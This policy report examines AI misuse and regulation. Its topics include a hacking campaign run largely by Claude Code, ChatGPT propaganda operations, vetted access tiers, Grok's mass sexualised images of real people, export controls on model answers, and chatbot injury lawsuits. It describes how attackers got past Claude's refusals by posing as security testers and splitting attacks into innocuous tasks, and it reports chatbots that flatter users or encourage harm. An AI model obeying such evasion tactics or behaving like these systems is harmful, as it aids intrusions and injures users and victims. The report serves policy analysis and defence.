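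### How the hackers used Claude

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The hackers used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude run programs and work through long technical jobs, and connected it mostly to open-source security tools that anyone can download. The hackers chose the targets themselves, and their software then split each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude to work on in parallel.

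Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work. The operators got past that training by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms testing defences. Each job also looked legitimate on its own, and the copies of Claude had no information about the wider plan.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators mainly decided whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At peak times, Claude carried out several operations a second, too fast for a person to direct each one.

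Claude's errors made it less useful to the hackers. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

The deception lasted long enough for the campaign to start, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic did not disclose how long the hackers had been active by then. Over the next ten days, its investigators traced the operation, closed accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Afterwards, the company improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began developing tools to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

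### What outside experts doubted

Outsiders could check very little of this. Within a day, a column in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, pointed out that companies exposing state-backed hacking usually work with government agencies, and that victims and independent researchers usually comment too. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other companies could have searched for on their own networks. It did include such traces for several groups in its September 2026 report on misuse.

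The Stack quoted a critic who thought Anthropic had spent the whole report showing what its AI could do for intruders. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The case would be a weak argument for regulating open-source models, since the hackers used a closed model hosted by Anthropic.

Other doubts concerned Anthropic's figure of 80-90% for Claude's share of the work. Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's independence and played down the human work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that the company's report applied the figure to tactical operations, while its website applied it to the whole campaign. People built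 the attack software and chose the targets, so Claude's share of the whole campaign was presumably smaller.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, which weakens some sceptics' doubts that AI agents could complete many steps of an attack without help. Anthropic is still the only source for the 80 to 90% figure, but its general account is now easier to believe.

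By September 2026, Anthropic was finding that every kind of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, worked in the same way. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations.

### What a provider can do about misuse

Anthropic could respond in 2025 because every request went through its service. It routinely bans accounts for hacking, and between March 2025 and March 2026 it banned 832 that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. After analysing these accounts, it concluded that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they coordinated the model's work, rather than for their technical skill. An investigator can recognise coordination only by comparing many requests, often from several accounts.

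A provider can also refuse to help plan an operation. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it declined.

If the 2025 group had run downloaded weights on its own machines, the model's publisher could not have stopped the attack, warned the victims, or reported the case. Companies that host models find and report misuse, while misuse of a downloaded model is usually discovered only if a victim investigates. Published cases therefore overstate the danger of hosted models relative to downloaded ones.

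### Propaganda written with ChatGPT

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. It described both in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff who apparently did not know who they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets.

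AI played a modest part. The Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). These reports helped OpenAI because operatives boasted in them about successes that it could then investigate. OpenAI found that articles planted in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts.

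Closing the accounts took away the operatives' writing assistant, but OpenAI had no power to shut the research centre or withdraw the articles. The operatives had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's existing ban on ChatGPT users in Russia.

### How attackers get round the provider

Attackers can also use a real customer's account. In several of the cases Anthropic reported in September, they did so with stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to the account. The customer pays for the computation, and the attack appears under the customer's name. One political activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

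Checking identity documents does not always help. Another criminal group used automation to pass the identity checks of online exchanges and marketplaces. It also lured people to fake verification pages and took over their accounts after they had verified their identities. The same methods might work against an AI company.

In 2025, the hackers got past Claude's refusals by dividing their work into harmless-looking pieces. All the pieces Anthropic found had gone through its own service, so its investigators could put them together. That becomes much harder if an attacker spreads the work over several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, again warned that attackers may use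 different models at different stages. Providers could share information about suspicious accounts, but they have the same privacy and antitrust concerns as they do with distillation.

An attacker can also use a hosted model for the innocent parts of a job and a downloaded one for whatever the provider refuses. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only about half a year in hacking, so the attacker loses less capability by switching than before. Stricter refusals can therefore push the worst part of an attack onto machines that no provider monitors.

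### Why rules about training miss this

The 2025 group used an existing model, Claude, instead of training a new one. It gave Claude tools and instructions and ran many copies at once. None of this changed Claude's training compute, which laws such as the EU's use to classify models.

Users can get better results from the same model by paying for more computation. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and some providers let customers choose how much reasoning a model does. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This is only indirect evidence that more computation helps, because developers also improved their models in other ways.

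Simply trying again also helps. Kimi K3 completed the British institute's simulated attack once in ten attempts. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9^n

This comes to about 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, and a real company might notice the failures. But an attacker with 30 targets can fail against most of them and still succeed, as the 2025 group did.

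Teams of agents can keep trying without supervision. The Chinese-speaking group with the two undergraduates had agents examine network equipment continuously, and in one month the agents identified more than a dozen possible previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Cost limits how far an attacker can take this, but by one measure it is falling very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost of reaching a score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, slowing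 to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that providers' posted prices fell much more slowly. Adjusted for quality, they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. The cost of completing a task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by 0.49 log points a year.

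Both findings can be true, because abilities become cheap soon after they first appear, while users who want the best results spend the savings on more computation. A criminal may therefore soon be able to afford an attack that only a government can afford today, even if the most ambitious attacks stay expensive.

Rules on access can deal with this kind of misuse better than rules on training. A provider knows how many requests a customer sends and how much computation they use, and it can question a customer further if their use looks like an automated attack.

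### Vetted access to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic already asks for more information from customers who want the most dangerous abilities. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but customers must pass vetting to get Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
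|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | None by default for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks that test critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

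Applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their registration details, and the US government helps review applications for the highest level. Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level.

Members must also protect their accounts, for example by replacing API keys at least every seven days. This rule would have cut short the three-week misuse of a stolen key, but it does not apply to customers outside the programme.

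It is hard to tell how much misuse the vetting prevents. In the hacking cases Anthropic reported in September, it found that attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not Fable or Mythos. The safeguards and vetting may have worked, but the attackers may not have needed the strongest model, or Anthropic may have missed some attackers. The programme sensibly also covers newer Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on one hacking test without safeguards, not far below the 76.3% for Mythos 5.2.

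Fable's safeguards seem to take little away from ordinary users outside the sensitive subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to the safeguards.

Security researchers can lose more, because an individual cannot get beyond the lowest level of access, however experienced. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A power company outside the United States needs a review involving the American government before it can use the highest level. Access for biology was even narrower at first. R&D World reported that when Fable 5.1 was the current version, only selected US organisations could use Mythos for life sciences, and only by invitation. Researchers can now apply for access.

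Anthropic can also withdraw approved access at its discretion, and in June the US order led it to switch off Mythos 5 for everyone.

Vetting also means collecting sensitive data. A contractor called Persona holds the IDs and selfies, while Anthropic decides how long to keep them. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, student cards or photocopies, which shuts out people without a physical government ID. TechRadar reported that some users feared Anthropic would use their data for other purposes, although Anthropic denied it. Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, which is awkward for a company whose prompts describe unfixed weaknesses in its own network. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store this data on infrastructure they control.

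Identity checks are easier to justify for hacking tools than for general use. If Anthropic demanded a passport from every Claude user, it would collect data on many harmless people, and professional criminals could still steal a verified account. Checking only people who ask for dangerous capabilities would mean collecting data on far fewer harmless people. The benefit is mostly temporary because open-weight models catch up, but until then defenders can find and fix vulnerabilities with a better tool than most attackers have.

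### Identity checks at cloud companies

Anthropic's checks do not affect a hacker who rents computers and installs an open-weight model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order.

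The proposal covered companies that rent out computers on which customers run their own software. It would have been more relevant to a hacker with a downloaded model than to the 2025 group, whose members needed only Claude accounts. But it would have required identification from foreign customers with no interest in AI, such as a shop that rents a server for its website. Checking only customers who rent enough chips to run a leading open-weight model (about 18 Nvidia H100s for Kimi K3) would collect much less data, but it would miss a hacker who needed only a smaller model.

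## Sexual images and weapons data: rules on outputs

Most of what Claude wrote for the hackers in 2025 was harmless until they used it against somebody. But a fake nude photograph of a real person hurts that person as soon as other people see it, so lawmakers can ban the picture. Rules on outputs work best in cases like this, when the output is public, people can recognise what is wrong with it, and it does the harm directly. They work worst when the output is private, looks harmless or is one step in a longer plan, and an answer that helps someone build a weapon may be all three.

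### The Grok images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X, his social network. A new editing feature let X users alter pictures of real people with requests as simple as "remove her clothes", according to SpaceDaily. From late December 2025, users flooded Grok's account with such requests, some about photographs of children, and Grok posted the results publicly.

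Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. It did so in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. Using AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. That share implies about 3 million sexualised images in total, or 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

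The nonprofit estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. This figure is less certain because it comes from only about 100 images in the sample, and it could be off by a fifth in either direction by chance alone. The researchers also did not look at the prompts, so the 3 million include some images that Grok generated from text rather than from a photograph of a real person.

Several countries banned Grok. X restricted the feature on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs. X held users responsible, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Police have since arrested people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse images, some after X reported them, according to Techdirt.

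In January 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The investigation concerned X as a social network. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app because of the way British law treated chatbots. Ofcom (2026) published another update on the investigation in October.

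### Laws on publishing, making and supplying

The main American law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real photograph. Platforms must also give victims a way to report such images and remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The requirements for platforms took effect in May 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

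Even if the removal duty had been in force in January, it would have dealt with only part of the problem. The Act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it would not have covered many of the pictures of women in bikinis. Victims also have to find each image and report it. At the rate the British nonprofit estimated, Grok would have made more than 500,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours allowed for removing the first. Civil liberties groups, by contrast, worry that platforms will delete lawful pictures because they have too little time to check each complaint.

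Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content before anyone complains. In September 2026 Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. This duty suits a company like X, which ran both the feature that made the images and the network that published them. X could stop most new images with one change to its product, whereas victims and prosecutors have to deal with images one at a time.

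British law also punishes people who make the images. According to SWGfL, an online safety charity, it has been a crime in England and Wales since 6 February 2026 to intentionally create a fake intimate image of another person without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Someone who makes such an image commits the offence even if nobody else sees it. The offence covers a wider range of pictures than the American law, including those of a person in only their underwear. It took effect about three weeks after X restricted the feature.

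YJLC, a British legal centre for young people, explains that in England and Wales it is illegal to possess sexual images of children, not just to distribute them, whether someone generated the images with AI or altered a photograph. A 1978 law covers realistic images, and a 2009 law covers cartoons and drawings.

Parliament has also banned some of the tools. *Purported intimate image generators*, a section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply anything for use as a generator of fake intimate images of adults. The government's bill for the Act included a separate offence for generators of child sexual abuse images, which also covered possessing one.

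These bans regulate artifacts, but they depend on a tool's purpose rather than its size or capability. They fit an image model retrained on abuse images, or an app that only undresses people in photos. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose tool such as Grok, which also makes harmless images. The EU's July amendments suit such tools better because their test is what a system foreseeably produces, whatever its maker intended.

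A broad ban may be unconstitutional in the United States. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Mike Masnick thinks people should shun these tools and those who use them, but he wrote in Techdirt that the law was far too broad and pretty clearly unconstitutional. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) accepts that the First Amendment may protect AI outputs to some degree. A law against publishing a fake nude of an identifiable person is easier to defend than a ban on the technology, because the state can point to a victim.

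### Images made on a private computer

X could restrict its own feature, but someone who downloads an open-weight image model can make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph without sending a request to any company. The table shows how the American and British laws apply if that person never shares the image.

| Rule | Status | Does it apply to an image that never leaves the computer? |
|---|---|---|
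| US crime of publishing intimate images | In force since May 2025 | No |
| US duty to remove images within 48 hours | In force since May 2026 | No |
| UK duties on platforms | In force, with further measures due in autumn 2026 | No |
| UK crime of creating a fake intimate image | In force since February 2026 | Yes |
| UK crime of possessing child sexual abuse images | In force for decades | Yes |
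| UK ban on supplying generators of fake intimate images | Enacted in 2026, with police guidance in October | Only to whoever made or supplied the tool |
| UK ban on generators of child sexual abuse images | Enacted in 2026 | Yes, if the user has a tool made for that purpose |

The British laws on creation and possession therefore still work in principle, but the police must first learn that the image exists. They might learn this only if they search the computer for another reason or if its owner shows the image to someone. A ban on possessing the tool helps in such a search, because a model retrained to produce abuse images is evidence even if the owner has deleted the images.

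The ban on supply takes effect earlier, before an image is made. Few people who want to humiliate a classmate know how to retrain an image model, and many will give up if they cannot find a ready-made app. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for police on the new offences, is therefore relevant to images that the police will never see. The ban will do less to stop skilled users, who can adapt an ordinary model themselves, although adapting it for this purpose is also an offence.

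American law is weaker on private images. The Take It Down Act does not punish people for creating a fake intimate image and keeping it. Even for images of children, the Constitution may protect some private possession. In *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled in 2025 that the government could not prosecute a man merely for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children in his home, where the images showed no real child. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision about obscene films. The charges of producing and distributing the images went ahead, and the government appealed the possession ruling.

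Once someone shares a private image, all the rules on publication and platforms apply. A victim can also act before that happens if she knows that an image exists and has a copy. SWGfL's StopNCII service computes a hash of the image on the victim's own device and sends only the hash to participating platforms, which can use it to recognise and block the image.

### Labels and watermarks

Another kind of output rule requires AI-generated content to be labeled. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generators of images, audio, video or text to mark the outputs in a form that software can detect, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are fake. These duties began to apply in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. China requires hidden labels in the file's data and, for some content, visible labels too. Labels can help when the harm comes from deception,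 as with a forged video of a politician, but they would have done almost nothing for the women in the Grok pictures, because Grok posted those pictures from its own account and everyone already knew that AI had made them. Labels also depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Users of the original Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, could switch off its watermark by deleting a line of code. Even when a file does carry a hidden label, a screenshot can remove it.

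### When a model's answer is an export

It is easy to see what is wrong with a fake nude, but an expert can need hours to decide whether a page of engineering advice is illegal to send abroad. The State Department's arms rules (ITAR) control "technical data", meaning information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a weapon or other defence article. The Commerce Department's definition of "technology", which Rozenshtein applied to Fable 5's answers, is similar but covers dual-use goods.

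Neither definition depends on who or what wrote the information, so Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that existing law can already cover a model's answers. A detailed plan for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. This conclusion is narrower than the claim behind the June order.

If a model's answer is an export, someone must be the exporter. Suppose a user in China gets a hosted American model to produce controlled data about a radar component. The user receives the data, so he cannot be its exporter. The Commerce Department defines the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of items abroad. The best candidate is the company that developed the model, runs it and gave the user access, since it decides who can use the model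 and what to filter.

The company could be liable even if it tried to prevent the answer, because civil penalties under the export rules do not require proof of fault. Showing that the user had tricked the model with a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company. That is harsh, because no provider can stop every jailbreak. The agencies could consider a provider's precautions when deciding whether to impose a penalty, but neither had issued authoritative guidance on AI answers when the article appeared.

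The exclusion for published information, which open-source programmers have relied on since the encryption disputes, covers an answer that repeats a public source. A provider might argue that all its model's answers qualify because the model learned from the public internet and only repeats what anyone can read. But a model can also combine its sources. If three papers each describe part of a component, a model might work out a complete design that appears in none of them. The exclusion may not apply to that design because nobody has published it.

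Public access to the model also does not make its answer published, because the provider sends each answer to one user rather than putting it on a website or in a library. The arms rules are stricter. They recognise only certain ways of placing information in the public domain, so a source that counts as published under Commerce's rules may not meet the State Department's test.

A government with good engineers could combine the same papers without a model, which weakens the case for controlling the model's answer. But according to the article, a model could also be used as a consultant, to correct mistakes and adapt the design to what the user has available. A small group without experienced engineers would gain the most from that.

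### What the Law Reform Institute tested

The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, tested whether models could produce such data. It worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department whether particular items fell under the arms rules. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of the US Munitions List. Every model gave information that probably counted as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks, so a determined user could probably get more.

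The test showed that the problem exists but not how large it is. The institute did not measure how often each model gave controlled information, and nobody built the items to check whether the instructions worked. A plausible but wrong design might still count as technical data in a legal dispute, even if it were of little use to an army. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid guiding others, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. The word "likely" reflects an expert judgement, since only the State Department can rule officially on what the arms rules cover.

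Providers are still in a difficult position, because whether an answer needs a licence depends partly on who receives it, and users can lie about their nationality and location. Sending the same information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, giving it to a South African in the United States may count as a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden. If providers refused everything that might be controlled, they would also turn away students and engineers in aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other fields.

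The article recommends that the government set strict requirements for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest, taking into account what foreign models already offer. This is more realistic than expecting providers to classify every answer. AI companies' foreign employees may also use unreleased models with fewer safeguards. For these employees, companies can copy the control plans that universities and defence contractors already use, which include staff screening and records of who used what.

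Even a good classifier for controlled data would miss some designs. A user can split a design into textbook questions about materials, electronics and fluid flow, much as the 2025 hackers split up their attacks. If a user abroad runs a downloaded model, the answer never crosses an American border, and no company sends it.

### AI findings in cryptography

The US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad in the 1990s, and in 2026 it began trying to contain AI-generated knowledge of how to break encryption. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and reported them to the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making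 much faster progress than expected. They had not cracked the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, reportedly asked the companies to pause this research. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. VandeHei could not determine whether every company complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a reprinted Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who said all three had complied. Google's research had come to a near standstill in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

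The companies' public account, a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), has a different emphasis and does not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They said they were also strengthening safeguards so that their commercial and internal models would not help develop new attacks on widely used encryption. According to the companies, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. The NSA had urged everyone to adopt those standards three days earlier.

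Geo News reports that the NSA is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limiting what commercial users can do with models, and getting a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these measures would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and thought the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research.

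Security researchers commonly keep an unfixed weakness secret for a while to give defenders time, and there is a good case for doing so. But the proposed rules could also exclude people who would help fix it. One of the sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Seeing a weakness first would also give the NSA a chance to use it before others could fix it, although in this case the agency did warn the public.

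Filtering the models' answers is the hardest part. A request for a new attack on encryption can look like a request for help with a theorem, and a mathematician may not know a result threatens a widely used code until she has proved it. Allowing such requests may help an attacker, but blocking them stops people from testing the codes that everyone depends on.

Secrecy about the findings can work only for a limited time. A researcher could remember the main idea of a mathematical attack and write it down later, whereas stealing a large model requires copying terabytes. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and to move the critical systems earlier. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, a Chinese laboratory could find the same weaknesses before either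 company has finished.

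## Injury suits against chatbot makers

A person harmed by a chatbot can sue the company behind it. The court then has to fit the chatbot into legal categories older than the technology. If the chatbot is a product, the person may only have to prove that it was defective. If it is a service, they must usually prove that the company was careless. If the company merely passes on other people's messages, it may owe the injured person nothing.

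### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and professionals. He grew attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the chatbot.

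His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Google had supplied the company with computing power and later paid $2.7 billion to license the company's model and rehire its founders. Garcia objected to what the characters had told her son, some of it sexual, and to how the company had built the app. The app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and its characters stammered, appeared to type, and often insisted they were real people. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words and that product liability law did not apply because the app was a service.

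In *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide what caused the death. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output was speech. The defendants had mostly compared the characters to video games and social media without explaining why the output expresses anything.

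On the product question, Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. One court had rejected such a claim from a mother who said that a video game had inspired her son's killer. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver said the app had distracted the driver. Conway followed the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

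This distinction between design and content works better for ordinary software than for chatbots, because programmers write the software's features and users or authors supply the content. Checking ages is clearly a design choice. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user is a design choice too, since the company trained the model, but it appears only in the text of its answers. A good lawyer could describe almost any harmful answer as the result of defective training.

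Conway also let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app's design and supplied chips that the app could not have run without. It would not have been enough to allege that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public.

The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four others before a jury heard it, according to Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case.

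Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, but lawyers pay attention to it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, cites it as a sign that courts are extending to chatbots the approach they developed for social media, which is to examine how a platform works. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, is more sceptical. It suggests that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope", though it also considers the opposite possibility, that such suits could destroy the AI industry.

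### The states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court in their own state. They coordinated the suits, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in them. The states mainly allege that OpenAI falsely told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe. They allege that the chatbot has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT flatter users so that they would depend on it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

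The charge about safety claims depends on what OpenAI told its customers and whether that was true. A court can decide this without settling whether a chatbot is a product or a service, the question that divided the parties in *Garcia*. But a company that promised little about safety would be less vulnerable to such a charge.

OpenAI answers that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that it introduced a separate version for them in August. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said under-18s need a parent's permission and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average reveals little about the heaviest users, who may be most at risk. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026)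 notes that the states' allegations may all predate the August version, though the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections did not work as intended.

The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That restriction would regulate how OpenAI develops its models, although the case is about what it told consumers. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

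Florida had sued OpenAI and its CEO in June, and the label matters more in that case because the ten counts include negligence and strict liability as well as deceptive trade practices (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). The state cites the accused gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. In a private suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

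Conway took a broader view of a company's duty. She wrote that under Florida law, anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to the public must take precautions if they can control that risk. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen this particular shooting, but it could foresee that some users would ask for help with violence. The dispute is over whether that general risk is enough to create a duty or the particular shooting had to be foreseeable.

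Recent social media cases suggest how far such suits can go. In Los Angeles, a judge upheld a $6 million verdict for a young woman who said she had become addicted to Meta's and Google's platforms as a child (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). But a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). An institution that deals with the wider effects of a harm may therefore have a weaker claim than the person harmed.

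### Why software fell between goods and services

American courts adopted strict liability for defective products mainly in the 1960s. If a water heater explodes, the injured family must prove that it was defective and that the defect hurt them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can prevent defects better than the family can, and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers. Doctors and lawyers, by contrast, do different work for each client and cannot guarantee the result, so they are liable only if they failed to take reasonable care.

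Software has features of both a product and a service. A company sells identical copies to millions of people who cannot inspect how they work, as it might sell water heaters. But software is intangible, some of it is custom-made, and the seller may keep changing it after the sale. For decades courts could often avoid deciding whether software was a product, because most faulty software caused financial losses rather than injuries, and courts handled those losses under contract law.

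An older case about a book, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), is closer to chatbots. Two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in the book was not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might also be a product. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms gives the same kind of information as the encyclopedia, but its maker may sell it as a tool to rely on.

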